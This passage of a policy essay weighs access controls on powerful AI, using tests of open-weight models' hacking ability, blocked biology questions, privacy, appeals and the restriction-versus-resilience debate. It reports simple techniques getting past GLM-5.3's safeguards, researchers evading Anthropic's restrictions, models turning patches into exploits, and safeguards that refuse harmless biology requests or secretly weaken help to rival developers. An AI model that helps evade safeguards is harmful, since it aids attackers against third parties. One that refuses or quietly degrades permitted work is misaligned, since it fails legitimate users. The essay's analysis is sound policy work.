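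Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI compared this model with Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. The table combines these results with details from Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

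| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | Kimi K3: 32% | Top US models: 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, attacks that could run any code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Top US models: 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 | Top US models: step 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Two best models: 6 and 7 of 10 |
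| Doing Life, a small company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: one success | Mythos 5: none, but close |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | Mythos 5: none |

Ten attempts are too few to say whether K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 is better, but they suggest that the two are similarly capable. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, so the price would not deter many criminals. AISI thinks the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed at roughly four to seven months, because closed models have improved too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both beaten Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up with today's best closed models in 2027.

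Other researchers get similar results. Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security company Irregular has a set of long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 did so that summer (Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

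These tests are weaker evidence about real attacks. The simulated networks have no human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended organisation. The tests may also understate how useful an open-weight model is to someone who can't pass an identity check. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The American models are better, but they will often refuse an attacker's requests, whereas K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

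The evidence on biology is thinner. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. AISI and CAISI tested K3 only on its cyber abilities, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other fields.

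### Was Anthropic's forecast right?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 29 September, its researchers wrote that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Z.ai had held that model back for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

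September was probably too early to say this. If Barry is right, GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models from around the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's free model is dangerous. The AISI test is better evidence, because the institute doesn't sell models and because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. By that measure, the first open-weight match came in November, about five months after Anthropic made its forecast and slightly earlier than it predicted. But Anthropic expected many companies to reach this level, and the published tests show only a few.

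### What a few months are worth

Whether a control is worthwhile can depend on how soon a substitute arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals would use a new model to do $100 million of harm a month to third parties. A control would cost $150 million to set up, prevent 60% of that harm, and deny legitimate users $20 million of benefits a month. Before the setup cost, its net benefit would be $40 million a month until an open-weight model of the same quality became available and the control stopped working. The control would therefore recover its setup cost only if that took at least 3.75 months.

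If that takes six months, the control produces $240 million of net benefits and gains $90 million after the set-up cost. If it takes three months, it produces only $120 million and loses $30 million. The general formula is

net gain = (*ah* − *b*)*T* − *K*,

where *h* is the monthly harm, *a* the share averted, *b* the monthly loss to legitimate users, *T* the number of months before the substitute arrives and *K* the set-up cost. The control breaks even at three and three-quarter months. With AISI's gap of four to seven months, it would gain between $10 million and $130 million.

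Leakage changes the result as much as time does. If enough people got in through resold accounts to cut the averted share from 60% to 40%, the monthly benefit would fall to $20 million, and the control would have a net cost of $30 million even with a six-month window. Once a substitute arrived, the company would need to loosen the control if it no longer averted any harm, because legitimate users would still be losing $20 million a month. But a substitute seldom makes a control completely useless, because some would-be attackers won't know how to run the substitute. If the control still averted $30 million of harm a month, it would be worth keeping.

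The formula leaves out the benefit of flaws that defenders fix during the window. Suppose that in three months they use the restricted model to fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited later, and that this lowers the harm by $5 million a month for the following year. That adds $60 million, so the $30 million loss becomes a $30 million gain. Fixes that prevented $2.5 million of harm a month would be enough to break even. This is the strongest reason for giving defenders early access, and a short window can be worthwhile if they work fast. But the calculation should count only fixes that would not have happened under open access. Defenders would also have found and repaired many flaws if the model had been open to everyone from the start, since more of them could have used it.

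A fix also doesn't protect people until they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. So a rush of patches late in the window could briefly increase the harm when an open-weight model arrives.

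Defenders had not finished repairing flaws by autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the many critical flaws made public in October, which some called "Black October", and cites reports that emergency responders were struggling to keep up. Lambert thinks this may show the system is working, as more people and money go into repairs, but he expects it to take a long time for the number of newly discovered flaws to level off. If he is right, even seven months, the top of AISI's range, is short compared with the time needed to repair the world's software.

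### Legitimate work that safeguards block

The $20 million a month in the example stands for work that honest people can't do. Nobody has measured the real figure, but Claude Fable 5 shows how such a loss can arise. When Anthropic released the model in June, the company deliberately blocked it from answering almost all questions about biology. Willems notes in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* that chemistry questions were blocked in the same way. An older Claude model answered the blocked questions, so a student asking how cells divide still got a reply, but not from the model they had chosen.

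Anthropic defended the broad block as the quickest way to get Fable 5 to everybody else. Its own tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and building a precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The block left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, because they would not have had Fable 5 in June either way, but it put them at a considerable disadvantage to programmers, who could use the model at once.

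Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. Since August, Fable 5 has answered most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and it can help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic also admits that, as a safety margin, the classifier blocks some questions the company considers very likely harmless.

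The remaining block affects people whose work benefits others. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist working on a similar drug today would be asking about a toxin, and a filter that checks only the question can't reliably identify its purpose. American rules on dangerous pathogens seem to have made anthrax research slower and more expensive, and a filter on the best research tools could do the same to a much wider range of research. The harm would fall partly on future patients, who are third parties just as the victims of a biological attack would be.

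Switching models can also make research harder to reproduce. If a safeguard passes some of a scientist's questions to Opus 5 and leaves others with Fable 5, the results come from two models. IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, advises researchers to record which model answered each question and to repeat important analyses.

Anthropic's main answer is its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved researchers more permissive safeguards. In September it was open by invitation only. The programme may well be the right way to solve the captopril problem, because it can check who the chemist is. But it also means that Anthropic chooses which biologists get more access, whereas the filter treated them all alike.

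### Who gets left out

Checks on users tend to favour people at large, familiar institutions. The strongest tiers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes accept only organisations, so an independent security researcher can't join them. A new firm may have no industry certificate, and a three-person company may have nobody with time to complete the application. Willems argues that requiring government approval of models before release would also favour the companies that can best afford to comply, and might let them influence the tests their competitors have to pass.

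People in poorer countries face further obstacles. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so even a simple document check excludes them. The partners that joined Project Glasswing when it expanded in June came from only just over 15 countries. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme much further, but software flaws elsewhere were just as dangerous in the meantime.

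Subsidies help with the price. Anthropic offers special plans to the heads of research groups at universities and nonprofits, who can add their staff once the company has verified them. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project. Even with these offers, biologists and chemists are still left with the weaker Opus models. Independent researchers can't get the special plans, which require an academic or nonprofit post.

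Lower tiers of access are another way to avoid shutting people out entirely. Toh and Jain would keep a basic tier open to everyone, even anonymous users, and most company programmes leave ordinary coding and patching unrestricted. This works well for a student learning to program, but less well for a technician at a small hospital, who may have to defend a network against someone using K3.1 Pro without restrictions.

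That technician can use K3.1 Pro too. The same open-weight models that weaken access controls also help defenders whom the controls leave out. AISI says people can run them privately, adapt them to a particular job and keep using them without fear that the supplier will withdraw them. They can also be much cheaper. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack on its systems. A government that banned such models to protect third parties would also take them away from defenders, and it couldn't recall the copies that criminals already had.

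### Privacy

An identity check creates a record that somebody can steal. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said hackers had broken into an outside supplier's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. Most of those users had submitted them only to prove their age. An AI company that stored identity documents with conversations would hold more sensitive records, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

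Better checks also tend to require more information about users. Willems argues that a company can distinguish legitimate work from misuse more easily if it knows who the user is and can read earlier conversations, but that this makes private and anonymous use harder. He expects pressure to collect this information to grow after any serious incident, because investigators will always find some record that might have given a warning. A journalist studying extremist groups, or an employee who suspects an employer of fraud, may prefer a weaker model that they can use without giving their name.

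Some of this conflict is avoidable. A university or licensing board could issue a digital credential confirming that someone is a qualified biologist, and the biologist could show it to an AI company without revealing a name. In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove that they are real and have only a limited number of accounts, without saying who they are. This would make it harder to run 20,000 accounts at once. The European Union's digital identity wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, similarly let people prove a single fact, such as their age.

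This privacy also makes misuse harder to investigate. If a biologist misuses a model, the company can ban the credential but can't tell the police whose it is. The issuer could keep the names and reveal them under a court order, which seems a reasonable compromise for dangerous biology questions but excessive for homework help. Credentials also don't stop a qualified person from lending or selling access to someone else.

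### Competition and appeals

A company that decides who may use its best model also influences which other businesses succeed. A security firm with access to Mythos can find flaws that its competitors miss, and a drug company with early access may reach a patent first. This influence is greater when there are few comparable suppliers, and as of December 2026 the strongest models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

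Restricting access for safety can also serve a company's commercial interests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited how much the model would help with building advanced language models, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic said it did this because recent models can speed up AI development, and noted that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The safeguard was meant to be invisible to users. The same model would give less effective help, so an honest engineer might not know that the help had been limited.

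Anthropic now includes a narrow set of such tasks in its list of blocked topics and says that Opus 5 may answer them instead. This is an improvement, because users can see what to expect. But Anthropic still chose a restriction that disadvantages potential rivals, and no outside body had to agree that it was necessary.

A government that leaves more of the checking to businesses that build on an AI model can make products less safe. Fast Company Middle East describes a mathematical analysis, by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a third researcher, in which a developer supplies a general AI model and another firm adapts it for a particular market. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the second firm alone, the developer may cut its own safety spending by more than the other firm adds, leaving the product less safe than it would be without regulation. In the analysis, standards for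 both firms work better. The result depends on the analysis's assumptions, but it is a reason not to make a small software company solely responsible for knowing who its users are.

Applicants wrongly rejected by a company have few options. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the second decision. By contrast, people refused a handgun licence by the police in Maryland can ask for a hearing. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent. It lets users whose accounts a social network has suspended take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body's decision isn't binding.

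AI companies can fairly object to explaining every refusal, because an attacker could use the explanation to write a better application. An independent reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and tell the applicant only the result. The review would need to be quick, because a hospital that wins its appeal after six months may by then be able to download an equally good model. The published rules for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's programmes don't appear to include such a review.

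## Which third-party harms from AI could a prescriber or a licence reduce?

Access controls have drawbacks even when they work, so it makes sense to use them only for harms they can reduce. They work best when the people likely to do harm are few and recognisable, when somebody can check that a request has a legitimate purpose, and when a rejected user can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

The table rates each control against eight harms. "Useful" means the control could probably prevent a substantial share of the harm with acceptable downsides. The ratings are judgments, because hardly anyone has tested these combinations.

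| Harm | Product approval | Prescriber gating | User licence | Buyer check | Restriction to professional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Limited, mainly for voice cloning | Little | Little | Limited, against repeat offenders | Little |
| Sexual deepfakes | Useful against undressing tools | Little | Little | Limited, by making users traceable | Little |
| Cyberattack | Limited | Useful for live test attacks | Useful until a substitute arrives | Limited | Limited |
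| Biological misuse | Limited | Useful for a narrow set of requests | Useful, except against insiders | Limited | Limited |
| Violence by users | Limited | Little | Little | Limited, by keeping banned users out | Little |
| Driverless-car injuries | Useful | Little | Useful for operating companies, not passengers | Little | Little |
| Defamation | Limited | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Pollution | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |

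### Fraud, deepfakes and violence

A scammer mostly needs AI for tasks that millions of honest people also do. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a phishing attack. The attacker scans social media for targets, writes each one a personal email and uses the passwords some of them give away. The model that writes the emails has no information that would distinguish phishing from marketing, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps. Requiring a licence to write persuasive emails would be absurd, and a scammer without one could use an open-weight model.

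Voice cloning is easier to control because a company can check whether the speaker has consented, for example by asking them to read out a randomly chosen sentence. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of preventing cloning without consent. A regulator could require a consent check before a product goes on sale. The speaker would then act somewhat like a prescriber by deciding who may clone their voice, and would have good reason to refuse a fraudster.

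A tool that makes fake nude images from photographs of strangers has no legitimate use for a prescriber to confirm, so removing the function for everyone is simpler. Identity checks would help the police trace offenders, but many offenders have no record that would bar them from access. Neither removing the function nor checking identity affects someone who runs an open-weight image generator at home.

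Very few chatbot users will ever attack anybody, and a company usually can't recognise those few at sign-up. An identity check might have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter from opening a second ChatGPT account, though she could have gone to another chatbot. The more important decision came after OpenAI's system flagged her first account, when staff had to judge whether to call the police. Their role was closer to that of a therapist with a duty to protect people from a patient than to that of a prescriber.

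### Driverless cars, defamation and pollution

Licensing the company that runs a driverless taxi can help protect people outside the car. Licensing the passengers would protect nobody, because they don't control it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. But a state could also cause harm by keeping out a company whose cars hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, as Waymo's appear to.

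Access controls do almost nothing about defamation or pollution. Anyone who searches Google may see a false AI summary about a person, and the searcher has done nothing wrong, so quick corrections and liability suit that problem better. Pollution from data centres depends on how much electricity they use and where it comes from, not on who uses the AI, so limits on emissions address it more directly.

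### Hacking and biology

Advanced hacking and pathogen research are better candidates for access controls. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to write a working exploit than to write an email, and those who do can often prove it. A security tester can show that a system's owner agreed to a test attack, and a virologist usually works at an institution that already reviews experiments.

An open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5 about five months after its release, so a licence for a hacking tool of that kind may be most useful in the first few months, before a substitute is available. Biology has open-weight substitutes too. Park (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and animals out of the training data, but Evo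 2 is an open-weight model, so people who download it can train it further. A would-be attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill, which provides another opportunity to stop the attack.

Product approval is less useful for both harms because blocking a model would also take it away from defenders and researchers. Restricting access by occupation is too broad, since "biologist" covers both virologists and people who survey bird populations.

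### Who could act as a prescriber?

A prescriber for AI would have to judge the particular use as well as the person. One of Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability is that punishing wrongdoers is inadequate, which is clearly true for an epidemic and often true for hacking from abroad. The likely prescribers differ on the other conditions, which concern their own reasons to act, their power to stop misconduct and the cost of detecting it.

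An employer knows what its staff are working on and can check a request with little effort. In the United States, employers already have to pay for many injuries that employees cause in the course of their work. They usually don't have to pay for a crime an employee commits for private reasons, unless the employer was careless in hiring or supervising them. A duty to check AI requests could fill that gap. But the employer also wants the work done, and a dishonest one could approve anything. Employer checks also wouldn't cover independent researchers, who have no employer.

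A university biosafety committee is more independent. In the United States, these committees review certain experiments and must include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the community. This gives outsiders some voice but no right to compensation. The committee also has expertise that most AI companies lack.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) identifies weaknesses in such committees as a model for controlling access to dangerous data. American biosafety policy applies only to institutions that accept grants from the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research. Members of the related boards that review research on people often have to judge studies far outside their own fields, and researchers find it hard to appeal. If a committee approved a disastrous project, the victims would probably sue the university,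 but public universities in many states have partial immunity from lawsuits.

A professional body could vouch for people who have no employer or whose employer won't vouch for them. It could expel members for misuse, and the threat of losing a career may deter people more than the threat of losing an AI account. But biology has no general equivalent of a medical board. A body that checks qualifications once a year also wouldn't know why a member was asking a particular question, so its approval would license the user rather than each use. It would probably take a law to give the body a duty to outsiders, since an injured person would otherwise struggle to show that it owed them one.

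A licensed specialist could run the model for the client. Anthropic already allows a similar arrangement in cybersecurity, called a "managed service". A security firm's staff use Claude for a client, who never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw answers. To get approval, the firm must explain how the service works and name a company officer who signs off on it. Offering the service without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

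This control is stricter than a medical prescription because the client never gets the model, whereas a patient takes the pills home. It could also help a small hospital that couldn't manage a powerful model safely. But because the client pays the specialist, the specialist may be too willing to approve the job. A client could also lie about owning the system to be tested, though the specialist can often check this easily, for instance by asking the client to place a code on the website.

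Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens after a bad authorisation. Contracts such as OpenAI's biology terms protect the AI company, not the public. A duty modelled on *Tarasoff* wouldn't help much, because a committee approving research on a virus can't name its future victims. A statute could instead require gatekeepers to take reasonable care to protect anyone the approved use might foreseeably injure.

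Strict liability would probably make gatekeepers too cautious, because a volunteer committee that could be ruined by one mistake would refuse nearly everybody. A negligence rule would allow for honest mistakes, especially if the committee recorded its reasons. Compulsory insurance would help compensate the victims of a smaller accident, though it couldn't cover the cost of a pandemic.

### A virologist's request

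Suppose a virologist at an American university is developing a vaccine against an enterovirus. She wants an AI model to predict which changes to the virus's outer shell might help it escape existing antibodies. Her request is dual-use because the answer could also help someone make a virus that vaccines don't stop. The process below combines parts of existing schemes and proposals.

The biosafety committee at the researcher's university would first confirm that she works there, has the right training and has a laboratory that can contain the virus. At least one reviewer with no stake in the project would need to know enough virology to judge whether the work could make the virus more dangerous. The committee would then issue a digitally signed authorisation naming her, the virus, the permitted kinds of question and an end date. The AI company would check the authorisation directly with the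 university, so a forged letter wouldn't be enough.

OpenAI's terms already require biology research to be "institutionally authorized" and treat a false statement in the application as a serious breach of contract. They don't specify that an independent committee must approve each project.

The system would compare each of her requests with the authorisation. Many questions shouldn't need authorisation. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan complains that ChatGPT refused to discuss whether acidity changes inside infected cells. The user suspects that the safeguards reacted to the words "virus" and "replication". If so, a better classifier would help with such questions more than a committee would.

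The system would answer her questions about antibody escape in the named virus. If she then asked how to make the virus spread more easily between people, it would stop and refer the request to the committee. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions AI models refuse, recommends that models refuse the most dangerous class of content to nearly everyone, whatever their credentials. It would allow verified scientists to get other sensitive content under institutional oversight, with tighter limits for select agents.

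The company would keep her questions, the answers and the authorisation number. The committee would receive a summary detailed enough to show whether the project was drifting from its stated purpose, so it wouldn't need to read every message. A DNA supplier could ask for the same authorisation number when she ordered genes, so someone who had deceived the AI company would also have to pass the supplier's check. If she used an AI agent to plan experiments, it shouldn't be able to order materials by itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends human authorisation for high-risk experiments and restrictions on autonomous purchasing.

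Her access would end on the stated date, or earlier if she left the university, changed the project without approval or misused the model. The company could suspend her access the same day and the committee could withdraw its authorisation, but neither could take back an answer she had already read.

A committee that meets once a month might delay urgent work during an outbreak. Its members might approve a respected colleague too easily, or miss a danger outside their own fields. NIH's draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), would strengthen these committees and extend oversight to all biological hazards. The public had until 19 October to comment on it.

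A qualified scientist could also hide the purpose of their work. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, September 2026) described five cases in which Anthropic had blocked scientists whose research could have contributed to a biological weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers got around geographic restrictions and concealed what they were doing. Anthropic withheld the names of the people and institutions partly because it didn't know whether the researchers wanted to make a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

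A committee might have helped by asking for the full research plan, which isn't available to a classifier that checks one question at a time. The committee would be useless if its own institution was running the weapons project. AI companies would still need to look for suspicious patterns and tell each other about them. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked the scientists voluntarily, so another developer might have let them continue.

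The process could also shut out good scientists. The forum user in Taiwan says their university has no institutional account and no budget for one, so they pay for a personal subscription. The forum posts are unverified, but OpenAI's biology programme accepts applications only on behalf of organisations. A national academy or professional body could authorise researchers whose universities can't. A PhD student in the same thread suggests annual checks of people's identity, qualifications and publications. This would let more people in, but it wouldn't assess their projects.

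### Licensing engineers instead of users

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes that anyone who engineers commercial AI products should have to complete training, hold a licence and owe a professional duty to the public. Engineers would help to write technical and ethical standards, and a tribunal could discipline those who broke them.

Unlike a user licence, which might stop a swindler from getting a voice-cloning tool, an engineer's licence might get the tool's designer to build in a consent check. An engineer's licence should therefore help most with harms from careless design. Sharma's example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some in less than four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, but hospitals had already used some on patients.

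The proposal has two advantages for third parties. Members of the public could complain to the tribunal even if they had never bought the product. And if a company ordered an engineer to release an undressing tool, the engineer could refuse on the grounds that they would lose their licence. That might be more effective than an appeal to conscience, because the company would have trouble hiring a licensed replacement.

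But a tribunal might struggle to decide which of several hundred engineers was responsible for a model's answer. Sharma notes that Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that AI engineering has enough agreed standards for a court to judge malpractice. Sharma replies that the field needs a profession precisely because a profession would create those standards. That is plausible in the long run, but early tribunals would have few standards to enforce. American licences also wouldn't bind engineers abroad, and criminals can still misuse a well-built model.

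### Restriction or resilience?

The main disagreement about AI misuse is whether to restrict access to dangerous capabilities or make society better able to withstand their misuse. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued for "nonproliferation", which means keeping AI capabilities that could be turned into weapons away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". Governments would track advanced AI chips, and companies would protect model weights from theft and keep dangerous capabilities from unverified users. The three compare this to keeping nuclear material away from terrorists.

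Their argument is most persuasive for attacks that are much easier to launch than to stop. A new virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. If a few thousand people have a legitimate use for advanced help with such viruses, and one unknown person might use it to kill millions, it is reasonable to inconvenience those few thousand people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach is brittle. The knowledge to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. If society relies on keeping a capability secret, one leaked model can undo the protection. Limiting AI to a few companies also means many products will share the same flaws. They favour "resilience", which means reducing the damage when something goes wrong and putting the main defences where attackers have to act. For phishing, those defences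 include email filters and browsers that block fake websites.

Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government's June directive against Anthropic's models had all three. A company's own programme for verified users doesn't bypass lawmaking, because the company is deciding about its own product.

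The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that giving defenders more time could be worthwhile. They also want DNA companies to screen orders, which is an access control on a physical product. So part of the dispute is about where to restrict access. Narayanan and Kapoor would do it at the DNA supplier, where a refusal affects few innocent people, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also restrict access to the model.

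For biology, it is probably worth restricting access to both materials and AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk any more than websites make it an internet risk, because the same limits on materials work in both cases. They are right about the materials, but restricting AI capabilities is still useful if some people get around those limits. Anthropic argued in 2025 that cheaper DNA, standard laboratory kits and widely available equipment were making materials less of an obstacle. Anthropic sells restricted models, so it has an interest in the question, but tests of DNA suppliers support its point.

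### Defences at the point of harm

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, tested DNA suppliers' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Of these, 36 shipped the fragments. A buyer could therefore easily evade the checks, though turning fragments into a live virus takes considerable skill.

AI can make screening even harder. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA no longer closely resembled the originals. Screening software missed many of the redesigned sequences. The team and the software's makers then updated the software, and it caught about 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team used computer models to judge which sequences might work and did not make the proteins, so the share of working toxins the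 software would catch is uncertain.

An updated filter protects people only if suppliers use it, and an attacker can go to a supplier that doesn't screen orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding system for verifying that DNA companies or AI developers carry out their checks. It recommends that DNA companies verify customers and look for dangerous sequences split across several orders.

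For intimate images, the main downstream defence is a legal duty to remove them. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires social media sites to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Sites had until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

An earlier experiment suggests that legal duties make sites more likely to remove such images. Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright infringements, which American law gives sites a strong incentive to remove, and half under X's own policy against nude images shared without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. This was a small test on one site, before the new law. Removal also comes after the harm has begun, and the victim first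 has to find the image.

Banks can stop some frauds because the swindler still needs the victim to send money. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the account receiving the payment. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund up to £85,000 to most individuals tricked into sending money to a swindler's account in Britain. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the swindler's bank a reason to look for suspicious accounts.

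The refund rule has had mixed results so far. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, cases of this kind of fraud fell by about a fifth in 2024, but the rule applied for only the last three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, but losses were 12% higher. The rule may have done more to compensate victims than to prevent fraud. It also wouldn't have helped Arup, because it covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

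Software patches protect people against hackers, whether or not the hackers use AI, but only if organisations install them. In 2017, attackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that already had a patch. Many of those people had never chosen to deal with Equifax. In 2024 the security company Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws that the US government had listed as already used by attackers, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Publishing the list may have sped up repairs, though organisations might have fixed these serious flaws faster than others even without it.

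Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tools for automatically finding flaws were freely available for years and came to be used mainly for defence. They concede that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They want more money to test these systems and reward people who report flaws. But they admit that the US government is bad at the sustained cooperation this requires, which is partly why a quick order to an AI company looks attractive.
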